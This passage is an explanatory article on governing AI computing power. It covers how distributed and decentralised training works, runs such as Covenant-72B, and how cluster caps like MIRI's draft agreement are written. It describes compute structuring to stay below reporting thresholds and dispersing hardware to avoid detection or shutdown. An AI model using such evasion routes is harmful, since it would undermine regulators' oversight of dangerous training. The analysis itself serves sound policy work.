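# Proposals to limit the pooling of computing power for AI

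## What pooling computing power means and why some want to limit it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of hardware to do the arithmetic needed to build and run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Pooling means combining hardware in separate places, or with separate owners, to do one job. Some proposals for governing AI would restrict pooling, on the ground that a rule aimed at very large computers achieves little if many smaller ones can do the same work together. The restriction could apply to cloud companies, the chips themselves or the networks that connect them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted an international agreement that would cap how much linked hardware anyone may hold without monitoring. Interest in being able to slow AI extends well into the industry. In July 2026, staff of the leading companies signed an open letter,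 "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not request a slowdown yet, but urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for one.

### Chips, clusters and two ways of counting

Developers train and run large models on AI chips, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines as high-end data-centre chips aimed at AI work. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed for drawing images. One chip is far too slow for a leading model, so companies link thousands into a cluster. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. They add that, in practice, most AI clusters are each housed in a single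 large data centre, because moving data over distance takes time.

Training is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and it uses more compute than any other part of development. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but answers to millions of users add up, and by 2024 most AI compute went to inference. Running a single copy of a model might take only a few dozen chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore conclude that a regulator will struggle to find every copy of a dangerous model once copies exist, so it needs rules on development as well as rules on use.

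Engineers count compute in two ways that are easy to confuse. FLOP is a total, the number of arithmetic operations in a whole job. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations that hardware can perform each second. The link between them is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of its top speed that the hardware really delivers.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the cluster threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. At 30 per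 cent utilisation, which Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, it would take about 39 days. A cluster a tenth the size could perform the same number of operations in ten times as long.

Pooling affects the two counts differently. The order's definition of a cluster covered only hardware in a single data centre, so several linked sites could together exceed the threshold while each stayed under it. The threshold of 10²⁶ total operations applied wherever the operations took place, but applying it depended on someone knowing that they all belonged to one run.

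### The case for governing compute

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. The amount of compute behind notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in the thirteen years before Sastry and colleagues' paper, doubling about every six months. Developers paid for this because performance on the training objective improves fairly predictably with more compute, a relationship called a scaling law. A government that can monitor or restrict large amounts of compute therefore has some influence over who builds the most capable general models.

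Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is also practical to govern, for four reasons. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings cover several football fields and need permits and power connections. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies, and NVIDIA held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design.

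Several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and other co-authors, calls suspicion about this healthy. It also concedes that compute is the wrong tool for regulating small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and a rule that covered every computing job of that size would cover a great deal of harmless work.

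Detectability is the property that depends most on hardware being in one place. A 100-megawatt site is hard to hide, but if the same chips were spread across many ordinary data centres, no single site would stand out. Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute governance works better when using a lot of compute requires a large data centre, and they warned in a footnote that decentralised training might undermine detection.

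Dispersing the hardware weakens the other properties less, though some more than others. Individual chips can still be counted, because a chip has the same specifications in a garage as in a data centre, but nobody can total the chips used in a given run without knowing which ones took part. A single cloud company can easily exclude a user, but exclusion is much harder when the hardware has hundreds of owners who each control only their own share. The supply chain is affected least, because chips come from the same few factories whatever their buyers later do with them.

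In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described massively decentralised training on gaming chips as technically infeasible at the time. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reported that start-ups had already trained models of about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on GPUs on different continents, over typical internet connections. These models were small by the leading companies' standards and did worse on benchmarks than others of their size. Even so, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that training can be detected "increasingly fragile" and forecasts that training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

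### Pooling and market concentration

Pooling computing power for AI means using many machines, perhaps from several companies, for one job. This can be confused with pooling in cloud computing, where one company's machines serve many customers with unrelated jobs. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) quotes the standard US government definition of the cloud as on-demand access to a "shared pool of configurable computing resources".

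Market concentration is a separate problem, which concerns who owns the machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 26, 19 and 16 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, or 61 per cent together, according to the Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Three firms could own the whole market without anyone linking two of their data centres, and a thousand hobbyists could pool their hardware even if no firm dominated the market.

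The usual complaints about concentration are high prices, conflicts of interest and the difficulty of leaving a provider. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* explains that moving data into a cloud is free but moving it out can cost thousands of dollars. Ramzanali proposes that the US Congress separate cloud businesses from their parent companies' other lines and require neutral treatment of customers, portable data and interoperable services. Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* likewise recommends divestiture, mandatory interoperability and access for everyone on fair terms.

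These remedies can work against a limit on pooling. A customer who can move freely between clouds can also use several at once, as some already do for resilience, and lower barriers between providers would make it easier to spread a training run across them. A regulator worried about pooling also benefits from having only a few large firms to inspect. The two agendas overlap on one item in Ramzanali's list, know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a cloud company to verify who is renting its machines.

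Some engineers go further and treat pooling as the remedy for concentrated computing power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents decentralised training as a way to relieve the compute bottleneck by letting networks of smaller actors build capable models outside the big data centres. It starts from the same four properties that Sastry and colleagues list, but favours the opposite outcome for them.

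### Distributed and decentralised training

"Distributed training" once meant training a model on several GPUs. Every leading model now needs many GPUs, so the old meaning no longer distinguishes one leading model's training from another's. Kryś and colleagues propose keeping the term for training that one organisation coordinates across physically distant sites, and using "decentralised training" when a community contributes the hardware and no central organisation coordinates the work.

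They sort training runs by how many parties contribute hardware and how many places it is in. xAI trained Grok 3 alone at one site, which is the traditional, centralised case. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres but ran the whole process itself, so that run was distributed. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a project of the start-up Prime Intellect that drew on many contributors in many locations. They have no real example of several parties bringing hardware to a single site.

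Large companies and decentralised projects pool computing power for different reasons. A large company spreads a training run over several sites mainly because it cannot get enough electricity at one. The biggest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Decentralised projects aim to build open, collectively owned models that could rival those of the big firms. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups in this field had raised around $145 million by mid-2025.

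People have pooled computers on a large scale before. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' machines, gathered about 280,000 GPUs at its peak and became the first pool of computers to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. By a naive comparison of speed, that equals only about a thousand H100 chips, and even this overstates its capacity for AI, since Kryś and colleagues caution that AI involves very different workloads. Still, the project shows that it is possible to recruit volunteers in large numbers.

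Most networks described as "decentralised" still have a centre, either a server through which the copies of the model synchronise or an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. A true peer-to-peer network would have neither, and participants could join without anyone's approval. No training project had reached that point when Kryś and colleagues wrote, though some had declared it as their goal. The difference matters greatly to regulators because an organisation that assigns the work can receive a legal order.

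### Four concerns

Kryś and colleagues raise four concerns about these developments. The concern most directly tied to legal thresholds is compute structuring, in which a developer splits a large job into parts that each stay below a reporting limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to money launderers breaking up deposits. Each cloud company would see an unremarkable customer. Spotting the full job would require a comparison across companies, which is difficult while providers do not share such information. Kryś and colleagues consider structuring much more feasible than it used to be, but say they do not know how likely anyone is to try it.

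A second worry is that capabilities will spread to more people. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware are already spreading them, and decentralised training would add to this. Its effect could matter more if companies that now publish their models stopped doing so. The later stages of training, which sharpen a model's reasoning, suit slow connections particularly well. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether wider access is good or bad. They write that governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralised models stay well behind the leading ones and defences improve.

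Pooling can make AI computing harder to detect because detection depends on large sites, as described above. A company that links five enormous data centres can still be detected through each site's permits and power lines, but detection becomes harder as the sites get smaller and belong to more owners. The problem also applies to running finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes networks that split a single request among machines in different places, and raises the possibility that many small deployments could together use as much compute as one large one without any of them being conspicuous.

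The last concern is that pooling could make it harder for governments to shut down a model that people are misusing or that is behaving dangerously. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, already makes shutdown harder, but running a large model for many users still takes specialised hardware, mostly in central clusters whose operators governments can contact. A peer-to-peer network is designed to keep running when any one machine drops out, so switching off one participant does little. Distributed training by a single company does not create this problem, since the company can stop its own run. A law that treated the two alike would therefore either burden companies over a danger they do not pose or fail to address peer-to-peer networks.

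### Why compute still matters

Kryś and colleagues still consider compute important and expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead. New training methods change how developers can use hardware without reducing how much of it they need. The largest cloud companies have the most chips and can adopt any better technique that a decentralised project invents. They can also afford the very fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

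Kryś and colleagues expect export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, to remain effective for the foreseeable future. These controls limit the supply of chips before anyone can link them, and linking chips does not create more. Linking can make scattered or slower chips more useful, though, and the researchers suggest that future controls could also cover networking equipment inside servers and memory speed. They did not estimate how much hardware a determined community could assemble from gaming chips and from small and medium-sized data centres, leaving that to later work.

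## How separate computers are made to work on one AI model

Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, and whether pooling distant hardware is practical depends largely on how long these exchanges take. Inside a data centre, special cables carry the results in a fraction of a second. Over an ordinary internet connection, the same exchange can take far longer than the computing. Researchers working on pooling have therefore concentrated on exchanging less data, or exchanging it less often.

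### Data-parallel training

The simplest way to divide training among machines is data parallelism. Every worker, which may be one chip or a whole data centre, holds a full copy of the model and learns from different data. One step goes like this:

1. All workers start with identical copies of the model's parameters.
2. Each worker takes its own batch of training data and runs it through its copy.
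3. From the errors, each worker computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error.
4. The workers exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Each worker applies the same averaged change, so the copies are identical again.

Training repeats these steps many thousands of times. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the number at about 235,000 for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters.

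The exchange in step 4 causes the trouble. A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters. For a model of 10 billion parameters, at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, that makes 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits:

- at 400 Gbit/s, a data-centre speed: 160 ÷ 400 = 0.4 seconds
- at 100 Mbit/s, a home speed: 160 ÷ 0.1 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

This is the time for sending the numbers once, in one direction. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, point out that the usual averaging method moves about twice the gradient's size over each participant's link. Prime Intellect's 2024 model INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, took about 23 seconds of computing per training step. With an exchange after every step over a home connection, the chips would work for 23 seconds and then wait 27 minutes, even if each exchange needed only a single transfer. Epoch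 AI calculates that training DeepSeek v3 this way at 60 Mbit/s would take 5,000 years.

The other difficulty is that machines fail. No worker can begin the next step until all have finished the last one, so a single broken machine holds up the rest. This happens even in the best data centres. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100 chips. Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy, but on a network of home machines, where somebody leaves every few minutes, a run that restarted each time would hardly advance.

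### Training for longer between exchanges

Local SGD reduces the number of exchanges between workers. Each worker takes many steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training procedure, on its own, and the workers average their parameters only occasionally. *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication training), by Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), adapted this idea to language models.

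DiLoCo has two loops. In the inner loop, each worker trains its own copy for H steps with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. In the outer loop, the workers compare where they have ended up:

Δ = average over all workers of (θ_shared − θ_worker)

new θ_shared = OuterOpt(θ_shared, Δ)

Here θ_shared is the set of parameters at the last exchange, θ_worker is one worker's parameters after its H steps, and OuterOpt is the rule that turns the average movement into an update. If OuterOpt only subtracted Δ from θ_shared, the result would be the plain average of the workers' copies. Plain averaging performed poorly, so the team used Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

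With H set to 500, the workers communicate 500 times less. The chips training a model like INTELLECT-1 would then compute for over three hours for each 27-minute transfer, so they would be busy about 88 per cent of the time.

The small loss of quality surprised many people. With eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism using the same amount of data and computing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Exchanging every 1,000 steps gave a perplexity only 2.9 per cent higher than exchanging every 50. However, the models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters. Most runs also began from a model already trained for 24,000 ordinary steps, although starting from scratch worked almost as well.

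DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once each time the workers synchronise, and the chips stand idle meanwhile. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) split the model into fragments and exchanged them one at a time on a staggered schedule. Each worker kept training while a fragment was in transit and mixed in the result when it arrived. They also shrank each number they sent to 4 bits. In a simulation, these changes kept the chips busy 95 per cent of the time over links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s, whereas ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s to do the same. Larger models did not need faster links, because the computing in each step grows faster than the data to be sent.

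The simulation left out the links inside each data centre, and the largest real training run used a model of 4 billion parameters and two workers. A link of 1 to 5 Gbit/s is also ten to fifty times faster than the home connection above. Nor can engineers simply use some parts of the method without the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a test of the overlap without the fragments, on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after 500 to 900 steps, which suggests that the fragments help to keep it stable.

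Streaming DiLoCo keeps all the workers in step, so a breakdown at one site still stops the others. A Google team dealt with this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), in which each worker trains at its own pace without waiting for the others. A central program, the synchroniser, collects fragments from whichever workers are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. A worker that drops out picks up the current version when it returns.

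To test this, the team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) while simulating the breakdowns of a system with 1.2 million chips. Each simulated chip failed about once a year, so the system had more than one failure a minute. Eight decoupled workers still spent 88 per cent of the time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a form of data parallelism that can drop broken parts and continue. Benchmark scores were nearly the same. The team used only about a thousand real chips, and its largest model had 9 billion parameters, so nobody outside Google can yet tell how the method behaves at the size of a leading model.

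Two smaller experiments by the same team matter more for governance. In one, they combined two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest workers 18 per cent behind the fastest, and lost no quality overall. In the other, extra workers joined for parts of the run, as idle chips might at night. Going from four workers to sixteen during those periods cut the total time to 62 per cent. A training run can therefore change its hardware partway through, so the size of its cluster depends on when it is measured.

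### Drift and memory

When workers train separately, each on its own data, their copies of the model drift apart, and the further apart the copies are, the less useful their average becomes. More workers make this worse. In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues went from eight workers to 64, using eight times as much computing in total, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. Epoch AI cites a later study in which going from one worker to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 workers implies that they would need six times as much computing as one data centre to get the same result. Nobody has tested that extrapolation, but it gives a reason to expect a few big sites to do better than thousands of small ones.

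Memory sets a harder limit, because in data parallelism every worker must hold the complete model, and the usual training algorithm keeps two further numbers for each parameter. Douillard and colleagues calculate in the streaming paper that, at 4 bytes per number, a model of 100 billion parameters takes up over 1,100 gigabytes before any work begins. That would fill fourteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. Plain DiLoCo needs 66 per cent more memory than ordinary data parallelism, because it also stores the last shared version of the model and its momentum. The streaming version reduces the extra to about 2 per cent of the chips' memory by storing most of it in the computer's ordinary memory. The model still has to fit at every site, which rules out someone with a single gaming card.

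Pipeline parallelism cuts the model into consecutive groups of layers and places each group on a different machine. Each machine sends its results to the next, and corrections travel back along the same path. Every small batch therefore requires transfers over every link, which Avraham and colleagues at the start-up Pluralis Research estimate at hundreds of megabits each time. Their system compresses these transfers about a hundredfold. No contributor to it ever holds the whole model, so an inspector who examined one contributor's machine would find only a slice of it.

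### Running a finished model on several machines

Inference can be split the same way. One machine runs the first layers and passes its intermediate result to the next machine, and so on until the last one produces a token. Some 70-billion-parameter models have layers 8,192 numbers wide, so each intermediate result is only about 16 kilobytes per token. A home connection can send that in little more than a millisecond.

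The main constraint is delay, because a language model normally produces one token at a time, each depending on the ones before, so every token has to travel down the entire chain. If each hop takes 50 milliseconds, a chain of ten machines produces about two tokens per second. Reported speeds for *Petals*, BigScience's volunteer network for running large models, are similar, at up to 6 tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and up to 4 for a 180-billion-parameter model. That is fast enough for a chatbot but too slow for many other uses. A network can still serve many users at once, because different requests can occupy different parts of the chain.

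Some developers want to get rid of the token-by-token trips. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* describes a design that produces a full passage on each trip through the chain. Its developers ran the design across three machines on the public internet, in a configuration the size of a 75.8-billion-parameter model. The test measured how fast data moved through such a structure, and it provides little evidence about how well a model built this way would perform.

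### Who pools hardware, and how

Pooling is easiest for a company that links its own data centres. It can install identical equipment, trust all the machines, and lease the unused optical fibre that already runs across the United States. Besides GPT-4.5, Kryś and colleagues name Google's Gemini 1.5 as a model trained across several data centres, though the distances between them are not public. Epoch AI's October 2025 report *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines how a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but concludes that developers will probably build single sites of several gigawatts first. Expanding a single site is simpler than linking several, as long as the company can get enough power to it.

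Compute marketplaces match customers with hardware that belongs to many owners. An owner offers a machine at a price, a customer rents it by the hour, and the marketplace starts the job and handles the payment. The marketplace doesn't join the machines together, so a customer who wants to train one model on rented machines in ten places must run DiLoCo-style software across all of them, over whatever connections the owners have. Someone could still check the customer's identity at the marketplace, since the payment passes through it.

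Volunteer projects run on donated computing time. At its peak, Folding@home drew on 4.8 million ordinary processors alongside its GPUs, but Kryś and colleagues calculate that the GPUs did about 94 per cent of the arithmetic. Volunteers have also trained language models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions an early run in which a community used consumer hardware to finish in 22 days a job that would have taken a standard server with eight data-centre GPUs over three months. The model was small, but the run showed that the approach worked outside a laboratory.

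Token-based networks pay their contributors in a cryptocurrency. The best-known is Bittensor, whose participants earn a token called TAO. Payment attracts strangers who may cheat, so the network has to check whether each one has done useful work. On Bittensor's training network, a program called Gauntlet samples the updates that participants send in and measures whether each one makes the model better at predicting text. It also assigns each participant specific data to train on. If an update improves the model more on random data than on the assigned data, the participant has probably copied someone else's work and receives a negative score.

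### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

INTELLECT-1 was a landmark when it appeared, and is now mostly of historical interest. Prime Intellect trained it on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 approved participants with eight H100s each. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Participants worked alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates at 8 bits per number. Epoch AI puts the exchange at 7 minutes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 8.3 minutes at the largest configuration, so the chips were busy about 82 per cent of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the model the participants trained was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an ordinary model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computing. If that is right, training over the internet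 made the model only slightly less capable.

A group at the company Covenant AI and the Canadian institute Mila trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Anyone could join through Bittensor without approval, but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, a data-centre chip one generation newer than the H100, because each had to hold the complete model. The pool therefore consisted of small professional installations, and gaming machines could not have joined it. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 contributing to each round and a limit of 20.

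Participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged heavily compressed updates. Out of every 4,096 numbers, each participant sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each participant kept a running record of what it had left out and added most of it to later updates. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time.

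Lidin and colleagues say this held with uploads limited to 110 Mbit/s and downloads to 500 Mbit/s. That is hard to reconcile with the size of an update, about 2 gigabytes, which would take nearly two and a half minutes just to upload at 110 Mbit/s. The limits may have applied to each chip rather than to each participant.

Participants shared these updates by uploading them to storage rented from the company Cloudflare, and a scoring program called a validator chose which ones to merge. Although anyone could join the network, it relied on the validator and a commercial storage provider, and a government could have approached the people responsible for either.

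Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary data centres. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the compute column, which is calculated with the same six-operations rule.

| Model | Where trained | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
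| Psyche Consilience (40B) | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | Data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

MMLU tests academic knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Consilience, from the start-up Nous Research, scored at that level, and INTELLECT-1 scored only a little higher. Covenant-72B beat both data-centre models on MMLU but trailed them on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. After further training as a chatbot, it followed instructions better than K2's chat version (64.7 against 45.5 per cent) but did worse at school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0 per cent).

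Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the network. The models used for comparison were also old; Clark (2026) notes in *ImportAI 449* that Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. The result is good evidence that slow connections need not ruin a model of this size, but it is not evidence that such projects are close to the leading companies.

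### Later runs

The best-documented run since then was smaller. Avraham and colleagues reported in July 2026 that 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections, had trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days. The model has 8.6 billion parameters, and training it on 500 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than half of INTELLECT-1's total. The run is important because of the hardware it used. The model was divided into seven stages, so each contributor needed enough memory for only one, and training continued as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as an H100 cluster would have. Pluralis ran the service that admitted new machines and assigned them to stages, so this network, too, had a central operator.

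Claims of larger models rest on weaker evidence. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes an early training run of a 100-billion-parameter model in 16 stages on single GPUs around the world, at roughly 65 per cent of data-centre speed. This is the developer's own account, and an early run shows that the system works but does not produce a finished model. According to MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026), 0G Labs says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025 and has begun to retrain it in public. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a still larger run that is only planned. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to scale, because training a huge model on little data uses little computing.

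Reinforcement learning is one of the later training stages that suit slow connections. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what the better ones did. Generating attempts takes most of the computing but hardly any communication, and the machines that do it can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating attempts took four times as much computing as the training itself. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed worse than the original model, though the cause may have been unrelated to decentralisation. Prime Intellect then trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

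### How far pooling could grow

Epoch AI found that the computing used by the largest decentralised projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the computing used for leading models grew about fivefold a year. In December 2025 the largest decentralised runs still used about 1,000 times less computing than models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B does not fit the 20-fold trend very well, since it used less than twice the computing of Consilience.

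Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to stop this growth. Stronger compression would have allowed INTELLECT-1's participants to train a model eight times larger, which would have taken 64 times as much computing because larger models also need more data. Overlapping exchanges with training could allow another fourfold increase in computing. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Few people have tried combining the techniques at scale, and Epoch AI expects some of the techniques to fail.

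Finding the hardware looks harder. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the time, and the largest single site held less than 2 per cent of it, so plenty could in principle be pooled. Epoch AI uses two precedents to estimate how much a network might attract. A 100-day run at Folding@home's peak speed of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4's training run, though this estimate is generous because the project's workload was so different from AI training. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware would buy roughly a gigawatt site, enough for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these precedents that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that the present growth could last three to six years.

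The starting point for that range is uncertain. Epoch AI gives Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times below a leading data centre. But the settings that Lidin and colleagues published (twenty participants, each processing 11.8 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes) imply roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would make the gap nearly 4,000-fold. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's range better, because Folding@home's peak is about 30 times that speed but less than three times the higher one.

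Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade, though it expects better algorithms and cheaper chips to help them follow at some distance. It concludes that if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres, the rules cannot reach models small enough for decentralised projects to train.

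## How a cap on pooled computing is written

Lawmakers have mostly regulated AI computing power through training thresholds, which are based on the number of operations used to train a model. A cluster cap instead limits how much linked hardware anyone may hold without registration or monitoring. Pooling weakens both kinds of rule, but in different ways. The hardest part of writing a cap is deciding which chips count as linked.

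### Two kinds of limit

The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to meet transparency rules, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or face penalties of up to $1 million, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a MIRI study. Neither threshold limits hardware, so a company could own a million chips and stay outside both until it trained a large enough model.

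Pooling does not change the total counted towards a training threshold, but the authorities depend on the developer to report that total. If the developer does not report it, they have to infer it from the developer's hardware, staff or finished model.

A cluster cap can apply before any training starts, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips will be used for. But the cap also covers hardware that is never used for training, and the rule has to define where one cluster ends and the next begins.

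| Rule | Status | Training threshold (FLOP) | Cluster threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶ (report) | 10²⁰ operations per second (report) |
| EU AI Act | Law | 10²⁵ (safety duties) | None |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10²⁶ (transparency duties) | None |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Proposal | 10²² (monitoring), 10²⁴ (ban) | 16 H100-equivalents (registration and monitoring) |

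### What Executive Order 14110 left out

President Biden's order used both kinds of limit, but only to require reports. It set a lower training threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its cluster threshold applied only within a single data centre, so a company with 60,000 H100s at each of two linked sites would have had no cluster to report. The cluster threshold also covered only machines joined by fast links. Rahman, describing the order together with the Commerce Department's proposed rule for implementing it, gives the link speed as over 300 Gbit/s.

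The speed condition left a second gap, because low-communication training can run over connections a hundred times slower. Developers still had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, so both gaps mattered most for hardware that nobody had yet used for such a run, or whose owner chose not to report one.

The order may have been good enough for its purpose. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball calls its thresholds a plausible first draft, since the basic aim was to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government about their plans. Those companies were not hiding their data centres, but a rule meant to stop training altogether has to deal with people who would hide theirs.

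### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft in November 2025 and has since revised it. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government has adopted it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes smaller steps that might lead up to it, beginning with domestic tracking of chips.

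The draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP and bans those above 10²⁴. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts lower, at 10²³, because anyone can already download many powerful models and the drafters want to prevent large modifications to them. Before a monitored run can begin, the developer must submit its code and data for review, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing.

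These thresholds are far below the computing now used to train large models. MIRI notes that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. But the thresholds are low enough to cover pooled training as it exists today. INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B each used between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so all four would have needed monitoring and approval. Covenant-72B, the largest of them, would have needed about 20 times as much computing to reach the EU threshold and 200 times as much to reach California's.

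The cluster cap is 16 H100-equivalents. That much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The cluster threshold in Biden's order was about 6,300 times higher. Because the cap is set in units of computing power, it allows fewer chips as chips get faster. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight B200s. By Rahman's figures for that generation of chip, eight of them equal about 18 H100s, so each participant's hardware would have exceeded the cap on its own.

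All the numbers are provisional. A technical body set up under the agreement could propose changes, which either the United States or China could veto. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the numbers immediately, for up to thirty days.

### Which chips count as linked

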